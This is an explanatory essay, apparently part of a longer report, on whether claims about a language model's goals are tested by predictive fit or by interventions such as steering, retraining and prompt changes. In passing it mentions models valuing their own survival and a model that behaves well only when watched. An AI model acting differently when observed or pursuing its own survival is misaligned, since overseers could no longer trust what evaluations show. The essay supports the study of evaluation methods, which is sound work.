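# Judging claims about an AI model's goals: predictive fit or successful intervention

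## Claims about a model's goals and two ways to score them

"This model prefers harmless tasks to harmful ones" is a claim about an AI model's goals. Researchers make many such claims, mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents. They claim, for example, that a model dislikes tedious work, favors one political party, or values its own survival. There are two broad ways to test these claims. A researcher can leave the model unchanged and use the claim to predict choices the model has not yet made. Or the researcher can change the supposed preference, or something it depends on, and see whether the model's choices change to match.

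A claim's predictive fit is the accuracy of its predictions about an unchanged model. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model, its objective or its situation, made to see how its behavior responds. It tests the claim only if the researcher first uses the claim to predict which choices should shift, in which direction and how far. This is called an interventional prediction. For example, if the claim is right and a researcher weakens the model's preference for harmless tasks, the model should accept more harmful ones, while its preference for poetry over arithmetic should stay about the same.

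Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to a model's preferences between tasks in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They showed the model two tasks at a time, from a pool of 6,000 that included ordinary requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and had it choose one to complete. They used these choices to compute a score for each task, then tried to predict the scores of 1,000 further tasks from the model's internal state. To intervene, they shifted that internal state toward a higher score for one task and a lower score for the other, and recorded which task the model completed.

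How much we claim when we say a model "prefers" something depends on what we mean by the word. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, treat preferences as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks". In that sense, predicting the model's choices well provides most of the evidence anyone could ask for, though a disposition also covers choices in situations nobody has tested. Gilg and colleagues look for something stronger, an internal representation of how favorable a thing is to the model in its current context. They give the example of ice cream, which a model might represent as good or merely as cold. A claim about this kind of representation concerns a cause of the model's choices, so the choices alone cannot settle it.

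### Where the claims come from

A value attribution method is any procedure that uses evidence about a model to make a claim about what the model wants, values or aims at. The evidence may be choices, written answers or numbers from inside the network. The main families are utility models, inverse reinforcement learning, questionnaires and linear probes.

A utility model takes in choices between pairs of options and puts out one score per option, such that higher-scored options win more often. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models two descriptions of a state of the world (one example is "You receive a pet parrot") and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, because a model may favor whichever option comes first. In their utility model the score of an option x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x), so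 that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If two options have equal averages, the model should pick each one 50% of the time. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the better option about 76% of the time. Fitting the utility model means finding the averages and spreads that best match the observed choices.

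Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences, since a model only had to name the state of the world it preferred. Wang and colleagues collected revealed preferences, which are inferred from what a model does, by requiring models to carry out the tasks they picked.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model's behavior to infer a reward function that the model appears to maximize. This function assigns a number to every possible output. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied the method to language models they had trained to avoid toxic text. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the trained model with a toxic output from the model before that training, then fitted a reward function that scores the non-toxic output higher by at least a set margin. Several reward functions can produce the same behavior, as *IR³* (2026)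 notes of a similar method.

Questionnaires turn a model's answers about itself into a profile of traits or values. Some researchers use questionnaires made for people, and *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) lists several, including Big Five personality inventories and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead wrote items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. A self-report can also be a forecast. One question in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a situation and continues "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you", followed by an action, and the model must answer with a whole number from 0 to 100.

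Linear probes use numbers from inside the network to predict a label or score, such as how strongly the model will favor a task. Many interventions change these same numbers.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs.

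In the transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its results to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. This running total is the residual stream, which *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes as a shared representation that the network's modules read from and write to. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains, attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, feed-forward blocks process each token's vector separately, and a final step after the last layer converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Because so much passes through the residual stream, it is a convenient place to take measurements and to intervene.

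A linear probe takes the readings. Gilg and colleagues use the formula

score = w·x + b,

where x is the vector of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means that one multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Researchers choose w and b using tasks whose scores they already know, and then check the probe on other tasks. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the model uses the information, a caution that Ferrando and colleagues attach to probing in general. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic, for example, and a probe that responds only to topic could still predict preferences well if the two go together.

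Steering interferes. A steering vector, in the usage of *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, without touching the weights:

h' = h + a·v.

Here h is the vector of activations that the model would otherwise have at the chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, a sets the steering strength, and h' is the altered vector, which the later layers process in place of h. A positive value of a pushes the activations toward whatever v represents, and a negative value pushes them away from it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) use the formula with v as either the weights of a linear probe or a vector made specially for steering. A common way to make the latter is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets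 of texts, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and subtract one average from the other.

A little arithmetic shows why researchers have to judge steering by behavior. Suppose v is the probe's own weights, w. The probe's score on the altered activations is then

w·(h + a·w) + b = (w·h + b) + a(w·w).

Steering adds aw to h, which raises the score w·h + b by a(w·w) for any positive a, even if no later layer uses the change. With w = (1, −1), h = (3, 1) and b = 0, the score is 2. Steering with a = 2 gives h' = (5, −1) and a score of 6. The evidence comes from comparing the model's choices after steering with its choices under a matched control, such as adding a vector of equal length in a random direction.

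### Three levels of causal question

The difference between reading a preference and changing it is one case of a more general distinction between kinds of causal question. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, association, intervention and counterfactual, by the kind of information needed to answer them. A claim about a preference for harmless tasks means something different at each level.

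- Association is about what one observation reveals about another. Pearl writes it P(y | x), the probability of y given that we have seen x. The claim becomes: when the model's internal score for a task is high, the model usually picks that task.
- Intervention is about what happens if we act. The notation is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if we set x ourselves. The claim becomes: if we lower the internal score of harmless tasks, the model will pick them less often.
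- A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened. The claim becomes: the model turned down this harmful request, and would have accepted it had it lacked the preference.

Evidence from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher one. Pearl gives the example of predicting what will happen if a shop doubles a price. Past sales data can't settle this, because customers may respond to the new price in ways the data never captured. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* presents a formal version, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined.

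Predictive fit measures association, even when researchers score it on choices they kept out of the fitting. Pearl makes the same point about deep learning in general, where testing on unseen data guards against overfitting but the system still only summarizes observations. Association and intervention are harder to separate with language models, because the researcher writes every prompt and so is always doing something to the model. A change of prompt counts as an intervention on a goal when the researcher deliberately alters one feature of the situation, keeps the rest the same, and uses the claim to predict how the model's behavior will shift.

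Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the three levels to research on the internals of language models, with refusal as their example. Their reasoning carries over to preferences. A probe that predicts choices supports the claim that the preference can be decoded from a certain layer. A steering experiment, which they write as do(h := h + αv), supports the claim that this edit changes choices under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish that v is the model's own variable for the preference, because v may mix several concepts and other directions might change choices equally well. It also doesn't establish that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

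A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one vector changed, whereas nobody can see how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. But from the rerun, the researcher learns only what the model would have done under that edit. To test the counterfactual claim about what the model would have done without the preference, the researcher must also know that the edit removed the preference and left everything else in place. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and most of the evidence about models' goals supports only claims about the effects of interventions.

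### Four kinds of intervention

Researchers can intervene on a model's activations, its weights or components, its reward or stated objective, or its situation. Steering is the standard intervention on activations, and its effect lasts only while someone applies it.

Changes to a model's weights persist. Researchers can retrain the model, as Mazeika and colleagues do to match its utilities to those of a citizen assembly, or make smaller edits to selected weights. They can also switch off a component, such as a single attention block. Researchers who edit one part of a network often assume that this part holds the behavior or concept in question, a claim called localization.

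In a reward swap, researchers replace the reward that a model trains on, or the objective in its instructions, and check whether its behavior changes as the attributed goal implies. In a related approach, Joselowitz and colleagues train new models on a reward function they inferred from an earlier model. If the inferred reward captures what the original training rewarded, the new models should behave much like the earlier one.

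Interventions on the situation change what the model encounters without changing the network or its training. Gilg and colleagues put "you adore cheese" in the prompt and look at the model's choices among tasks that involve cheese. They also have the model play an evil character. A tester who suspects that a model behaves well only when watched can add or remove signs that someone is watching.

The four kinds of intervention require different levels of access to a model. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can change its situation, but steering and editing require access to the network's internals, and swapping a training reward requires a training run. All four can cause unintended changes in behavior. For example, a large enough change to the activations may stop a model from choosing harmful tasks only because it no longer writes sensible text. Bhalla and colleagues therefore measure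 the coherence of the output as well as the success of the edit.

### Why the choice of test matters for safety

Suppose a company must decide whether to release an AI assistant, and its testers report that the model prefers harmless tasks. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the risk from AI systems depends on their propensities, including goals and values, as well as their capabilities. A highly capable system that is inclined to harm people is more worrying than an equally capable one that isn't. The testers' report should therefore carry some weight, but how much depends on what the company plans to do with it.

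If the company wants an alarm that flags requests the model is likely to handle badly, predictive fit may be enough. The alarm can use something that merely correlates with the preference, as long as real requests resemble the ones in the test. But suppose the harmful requests in the test were also longer and ruder than the harmless ones. A model that avoids long, rude requests would then have the same test record as one that avoids harmful requests, and a short, polite request for help with a crime might get through. Testers can separate the two explanations by intervening on the situation, rewriting the requests so that only their harmfulness varies, much as Gilg and colleagues pair harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topic.

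A company that wants to strengthen the preference, by steering or retraining, instead needs evidence that changing the supposed preference changes the choices, and it needs to know what else changes. Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability methods in general should face this test, and they treat intervention as a fundamental goal of the field. They say researchers have systematically tested few methods this way. One of the three reasons they give is that the features interpretability methods identify for predicting behavior are not the same as those researchers use to steer it. They call this the "predict/control discrepancy", a phrase they credit to 2024 work by Wattenberg and Viégas.

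*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, ties understanding less closely to control. It counts someone as understanding a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms either to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical ends. This seems the better view for goals, because a model might have a preference that no existing tool can change, and a tester who can predict its effects would still know something useful. But predicting behavior on arbitrary inputs is hard, since a model in use will receive requests that nobody thought to test. Joshi and colleagues argue that for safety-critical uses people must therefore ask why a method works and when it will stop working. The same concern underlies the standards researchers have proposed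 for claims about a model's goals.

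## Theory: what behavior can and cannot reveal about a goal

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a system to have a goal. Interpretationists hold that all it takes is for attributing the goal to the system to predict its behavior well enough. On the causal view, a goal must help produce the behavior, so changing the goal would change what the system does. Successful prediction is then only evidence that the system has the goal.

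### Goals as patterns that predict behavior

The best-known form of interpretationism is the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in *True Believers* (1981). Taking this stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. People do this with each other all the time. It also works with a chess computer. We can predict that the computer won't take a knight if it would later lose a rook as a result.

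In Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior across many cases. Having a belief or desire just means that the most predictive interpretation of the system includes it. Dennett denies that this makes goals a matter of opinion, because although observers can choose whether to take the stance, whether its predictions come true is an objective fact.

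Goldstein and Lederman apply the idea to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Under their definition, quoted by Smolin and Wilder in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if its actions are predictable enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires.

Dennett requires that attributing a goal add predictive power, since otherwise almost anything could be said to have one. His example is a lectern that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This attribution adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to fit. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* sets a stricter test. It denies that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room near 68 degrees, because a single mechanical rule, that the switch closes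 at 66 degrees and opens at 70, covers the same behavior. A language model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" would fail this test too. The rule about the word explains everything the model does, including its refusal to discuss bomb calorimeters, which chemists use to measure heat, so we don't need to say that it wants to prevent harm.

Smolin and Wilder show how to rule out trivial attributions like the lectern's when the system is a language model, though they study beliefs and not goals. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 outputs per case, including probability estimates, decisions and bets. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict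 the others. One number can encode arbitrary behavior if any function may connect it to the answers, so they required the probability of each decision to move steadily in one direction as the belief grows stronger. Even with this restriction, the predictions for the most capable models put between 80% and 95% of comparisons in the right order. Similarly, a fitted goal explains something only if the researcher has limited beforehand how the goal may connect to behavior.

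### Goals as causes

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down won't cause one. The philosopher James Woodward bases an account of causation on this contrast in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with another cause of Y. If X is a model's preference for harmless tasks and Y is its choices, a steering vector might fail the first requirement. It could make the model pick harmful tasks by causing it to misread the task descriptions, which would change its choices as predicted without changing its preference.

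Ian Hacking used manipulation as a test of whether unobservable things exist. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes how physicists changed the electric charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and comments, "if you can spray them then they are real". When scientists can rely on a thing's effects to investigate something else, they have good reason to believe it exists, even if theories about it change. Likewise, a researcher who can reliably change a model's choices with a certain vector has good reason to think that the vector acts on something in the network, but not yet that it acts on a preference for harmless tasks.

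Psychologists have had a similar argument about tests. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in test scores. A correlation between the scores and other measures isn't enough. By this standard, a questionnaire measures a model's honesty only if a less honest model would score lower because it is less honest. A model that has learned how an honest person would answer might score high whether or not it is honest.

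Those who hold the causal view still have to use behavior to work out what to look for. Nobody could identify an internal state as a preference without some idea of what a preference does. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers who want to find beliefs and desires inside a model should start from what the model does.

### The interpretationist reply

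An interpretationist can reply that the pattern to be predicted already includes behavior under intervention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that the attitudes we attribute to a system also predict what it would do in circumstances that do not arise. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), interpretationists agree on this with dispositionalists, who identify beliefs and desires with tendencies to act.

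Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict each movement of the broker's fingers. But the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern that includes what would have happened as well as what did happen.

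The reply removes most of the dispute about interventions on a model's situation. In the earlier example, a model refused harmful requests in testing only because they were long and rude. Someone who holds the causal view will say that harmfulness did not cause the refusals. An interpretationist will say that "prefers harmless tasks" is a poor interpretation because it predicts the wrong behavior for short, polite harmful requests. Both would run the same experiment and reject the same claim.

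Such experiments have no natural end, however. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse running through a maze toward some cheese wants that piece or any piece, and whether it would still run if it could only eat the cheese later. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and reflects only the fit between a formal model and the system. That conclusion seems too strong, because an experimenter could answer each question by moving, swapping or delaying the cheese. But they do establish that "the mouse wants cheese" is shorthand for many predictions, and a researcher has to say which of them the claim includes.

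Interventions inside the network are harder for an interpretationist to explain. Two models could make the same choice in every possible situation, even though one computes a harmfulness score and uses it each time while the other looks up a stored answer for each possible prompt. An interpretationist would attribute the same preference to both because, as Lederman and Mahowald note, interpretationism doesn't require a preference to correspond to any particular internal state. On the causal view, only the model with the score has a preference that someone could strengthen or weaken. Ned Block used this kind of lookup machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior.

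Nobody could build the lookup model, because there are too many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts that are 20 tokens long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett similarly says that versatile behavior severely constrains what a system is like inside. But systems that behave alike can still differ inside in ways that matter. A real model might avoid weapons requests through one mechanism and fraud requests through another. "It prefers harmless tasks" would predict its choices equally well whether it had one mechanism or two. But if it had two, an edit that removed its aversion to weapons requests might leave it just as unwilling to help with fraud. Someone who only needs forecasts can ignore this difference, but someone who wants to change the preference mainly needs to find out whether the mechanism is shared.

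### Two goals that fit the same 100 choices

Even if both sides agree that a claim about a model's goal covers behavior in new situations, a researcher only has data from some situations. A small example shows how much this can leave open.

Suppose a user states an opinion and a language model must choose between two draft replies. One hypothesis is that the model values accuracy, and another is that it values agreement with the user. In all 100 choices a researcher observed, one draft was accurate and agreed with the user, while the other was inaccurate and disagreed. In 90 of them, the model chose the draft that was accurate and agreed with the user.

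The researcher fits a simple utility model. Each draft gets a score of a points if it is accurate and g points if it agrees with the user, and the probability of choosing the first draft over the second is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)),

where D is the first draft's score minus the second's. In the observed choices, D is always a + g. Any pair of values with a + g = 2.2 gives a probability of 90%, which matches the data as closely as possible.

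Now the researcher writes new pairs in which the accurate draft disagrees with the user and the inaccurate one agrees. The difference in scores becomes a − g.

| Attributed goal | a | g | Chooses accurate draft, observed pairs | Chooses accurate draft, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement only | 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| Both equally | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
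| Accuracy, with a dislike of agreeing | 3.2 | −1.0 | 90% | 98.5% |

Observing a million more choices of the original kind would give a precise estimate of the sum of a and g but would not show how that sum is split between them. Holding back some of the choices and predicting them doesn't help either, because every row of the table makes the same predictions for those too. If two of the 100 original pairs had separated accuracy from agreement, the accuracy-only and agreement-only goals would differ on at most two choices, which could easily be attributed to chance.

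Twenty of the new pairs would be far more informative. If the model chose the accurate draft in 17 of them, the data would favor the accuracy-only goal over the agreement-only goal by a factor of 9^14, or more than 20 trillion. The researcher could also estimate both weights, which would be about 2.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for agreement. But the new pairs separate only the features that the researcher thought to separate. If the accurate draft were also the longer one in every pair, a goal of writing at length would fit the choices as well as a goal of accuracy.

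### Many reward functions, one behavior

In the toy example, behavior in new situations can distinguish the goals. Other goals are harder to tell apart because they recommend the same behavior in every situation. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied this problem most closely. In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward at each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the total reward, with later rewards weighted less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

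Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because they all earn the same reward. Since the observed behavior doesn't single out one reward function, they added a criterion for choosing among the candidates, preferring one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

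An earlier paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), describes a large family of changes to a reward that leave optimal behavior as it was. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s', add to its reward

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The additions nearly all cancel. Over the first two steps they sum to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) plus γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Over a long run only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Engineers use this technique, called potential-based shaping, to give a learning agent hints without changing what it ought to learn.

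Suppose a robot can leave a building through the hall, for a reward of 5, or through the kitchen, for a reward of 3. If the kitchen is given a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0, with no discounting, the robot gets 10 for entering the kitchen and 3 − 10 = −7 for leaving it, which still adds up to 3. The hall is still the better route, so the robot never enters the kitchen. But a researcher who happened to infer the second reward function might report that the robot places a high value on being there.

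*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) summarizes Amin and Singh's classification of the ambiguities in inferring a reward from behavior. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number is harmless, because the order of preference stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if one can observe optimal behavior in enough environments where actions have different consequences. The ambiguity from shaping remains even then, because shaping preserves the best policy however the states are connected. This is harmless for a perfect planner, as long as nobody reads meaning into the individual numbers. But a robot that looked only one step ahead would go into the kitchen for the 10 points. The two reward functions are interchangeable only for an agent that plans well, which is one reason retraining a model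 on an inferred reward may not reproduce the original behavior.

### Goals and rationality

A chess player who keeps losing may want to win but play badly, or may be a skilled player losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same ambiguity arises for any agent. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

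For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. This is true because a planner could produce that policy whatever reward function it receives. So behavior can't rule out any reward function unless we also assume something about how rational the agent is.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then exhibit three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

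- The agent has no goals (the reward is zero everywhere), and its planner always produces π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and it greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Any compatible pair contains enough information to work out π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The three absurd pairs add only a few lines of code to π, so they are close to the simplest possible. If an agent pursues R with planner p, its behavior is equally compatible with the reward −R and a planner that applies p to the negative of whatever reward it is given. These two explanations differ by only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

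These results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language to measure length in. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations people would accept are more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because a realistic account of human planning has to include many specific biases. For example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifts after they see an irrelevant number, and a full account would have to include why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

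The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its proofs use nothing specific to humans, so they apply to AI models too. The proofs also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches, so the interpretationist's larger pattern of behavior doesn't help by itself. But an interpretationist can also assume that the agent is rational. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality, revises downward as needed, and attributes the desires that the system ought to have. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they hold that people must share some of them, since people often agree about each other's motives.

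Research on language models relies on such assumptions too, often without saying so. Mazeika and colleagues cancel out a model's tendency to pick the first option, treating it as a bias and not as something the model wants. That is surely sensible, but they could not have inferred this distinction from any record of the model's choices.

Intervention can eliminate some of the absurd explanations. If an agent has no goals and its planner ignores rewards, then giving it a different reward should change nothing, and experimenters can test this. Intervention cannot distinguish an agent that maximizes a quantity from one that minimizes the negative of that quantity. Raising the quantity in the first agent has the same effect as lowering its negative in the second, so the two descriptions imply the same result in every experiment. The difference is arguably one of wording, and we may as well choose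 the description in which the agent is competent.

### Bounds on behavior in a new environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that if an agent is rational and we know what it is trying to achieve, its past behavior narrows down what it might do in a new setting, sometimes enough to rule an action out and sometimes not. The proof relies on four main assumptions.

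- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever that model rates best on average.
- The agent is grounded: its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the environment where the observer has watched it.
- The observer knows the outcome that the agent is maximizing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has data on what follows from every available decision.
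- The new environment differs in a known way, because something fixes one or more variables at set values.

The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. With treatment 1, 40% of all patients have both that level and a good outcome, and with treatment 0 only 20% do. Now the AI will treat patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone that level of blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

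The data cannot show which treatment the AI expects to work better for the new patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would fare if the drug changed their blood pressure, so the AI may believe anything about them. It may expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues write out two causal models that agree with everything observed, and an AI with either one would have behaved identically in training. In one model, treatment 1 succeeds for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while in the other the figures are 40% and 80%.

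Their first theorem gives the general condition. For a good-or-bad outcome, and with no other information about the patient, an observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(good, z) > P_d*(good, z) + 1 − P_d*(z).

Here z is the value that the new environment imposes, P_d(good, z) is the share of cases that had both a good outcome and that value under decision d, and P_d*(z) is the share that had that value under d*. The left side is the worst that the agent could believe about d, and the right side is the best it could believe about d*. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6, so treatment 0 stays possible. If 90% of patients already had the imposed blood pressure, and the shares that also had good outcomes were 70% and 20%, then 0.7 would exceed 0.2 + 0.1, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Prediction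 works best when the new environment imposes a value that was already common in the old one.

Bellot and colleagues also loosen the assumptions. The table gives the smallest advantage the AI might see in each treatment over the other, on a scale where −1 means the data give no information. If both numbers in a row are negative, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

| Assumptions about the medical AI | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
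|---|---|---|
| All four hold | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs are slightly off (by at most 0.1 in total variation, a measure of the distance between probability distributions) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is good at least 90% of the time when the real outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues a proxy with an unknown relation to the real outcome | −1 | −1 |
| The observer does not know how the environment has changed | −1 | −1 |

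The fourth row matters most for claims about goals. The theorem mostly concerns uncertainty about an agent's beliefs and assumes its goal is known. If the goal is also unknown, and nothing ties it to what the observer can measure, past behavior rules out nothing the agent might do in the new environment.

Some questions about an AI's motives can't be answered from its behavior, even when its goal is known. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI intends to be fair with respect to an attribute such as gender if, in its own model of the world, changing a person's gender would not change the expected outcome of its decision. They prove that every possible record of behavior is compatible with both perfect fairness in this sense and a large degree of unfairness. The definition is counterfactual, which is the highest of Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge, and the observer's data come from the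 lower two.

Because the first theorem is an "if and only if", more data from the same environment cannot improve on it. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds tighten when the agent is grounded in several environments in which experimenters have fixed different variables. Further assumptions about how the variables affect one another can also tighten the bounds. Real language models may not maximize anything consistently, and the bounds are looser for an agent that ignores small differences in value.

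### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a practical version of this problem in the 1970s. Governments used large statistical models, fitted to decades of data, to forecast the effects of policies they had not yet tried. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models could forecast well under existing policies and still be useless for choosing new ones. The relationships in the models reflected how people behaved given what they expected the government to do. A new policy would change those expectations, and therefore the relationships.

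The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is really

u = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

in percentage points, because firms hire more when prices rise faster than anyone expected. If people have long expected inflation of 2%, then years with 4% inflation will have 4% unemployment, and a statistical model that leaves out expectations will fit perfectly. A government that relies on it might hold inflation at 6% in the hope of getting unemployment down to 3%. That would work only until people came to expect 6%, when unemployment would return to 5% and the inflation would remain. In the United States, high inflation and high unemployment did arrive together in the mid-1970s, although a jump in oil prices was also partly to blame.

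Lucas thought economists should build their models from things that policy changes don't affect, chiefly people's preferences and the available technology. Knowing an AI model's goals is useful for the same reason. A goal should stay the same when the situation changes, so it allows predictions that a list of past behavior does not. But fitting scores to a model's choices and calling them utilities does not make them stable. They may only describe how the model responds to one style of prompt, much as the economists' equations described how people responded to one style of government. To find out, a researcher has to change the prompts and see whether the old scores still predict the new choices.

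## Observational studies: goals scored by how well they predict

Most evidence about what language models prefer comes from forced choices between two options. Researchers fit a utility model to some of the choices and test it on the rest.

### Fitting a utility model

Suppose we want to score three tasks: writing a poem, sorting a list and filling in a tax form. We have a model choose between the poem and the list 20 times. It picks the poem all ten times when the poem comes first, but only six times out of ten when the poem comes second. Position matters, so we pool the two orders and count 16 choices out of 20 for the poem. In the same way, we count 14 choices out of 20 for the list over the form.

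Next we need a rule that connects scores to choices. A random-utility model assumes that an option's appeal on any occasion is a fixed score u plus some random noise, and that the model picks whichever option comes out ahead. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logit formula, the same one that fitted the choices between two draft replies:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

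Mazeika and colleagues instead assume normally distributed noise, which gives their formula with Φ. The logit probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so we can set the form's score to 0.

We then choose the scores by maximum likelihood. We multiply the probabilities that candidate scores give to the model's actual choices, and keep the scores with the largest product. If the poem and the list had equal scores, the product for their 20 choices would be 0.5^20. A gap of 1.39 gives the largest possible product, 0.8^16 × 0.2^4, which is about 47 times as large. The best gap between the list and the form is 0.85, so the scores are 0 for the form, 0.85 for the list and about 2.23 for the poem.

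Two gaps can always fit two pairs, so only the pair we left out can test the scores. A gap of 2.23 implies that the model will choose the poem over the form 90% of the time, or about 18 times out of 20. If it usually chooses the form, its preferences are circular and no set of scores can describe them. Real studies have many more pairs than options, so they use maximum likelihood to find the scores that best fit all the pairs together.

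Pooling the two orders is a crude correction for position. Wang and colleagues add a term for the advantage of coming first to the formula. The economists Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, subtract that advantage. If the poem's real advantage is 2 and first place is worth 1, the first option's lead is 3 when the poem comes first and −1 when the list does. Half the difference between 3 and −1 is 2, the poem's real advantage.

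Buchanan and Foster also prove that the random-utility rule holds automatically for a model that answers with a single token. The model gives each possible token a number, called a logit, and the standard way of turning logits into probabilities is mathematically identical to a random-utility model with the logits as scores. Every model therefore has "utilities" for the answers to any one prompt, even if its answers are senseless. These utilities are evidence of a preference only if the same scores predict the model's answers across many prompts.

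### Utility Engineering

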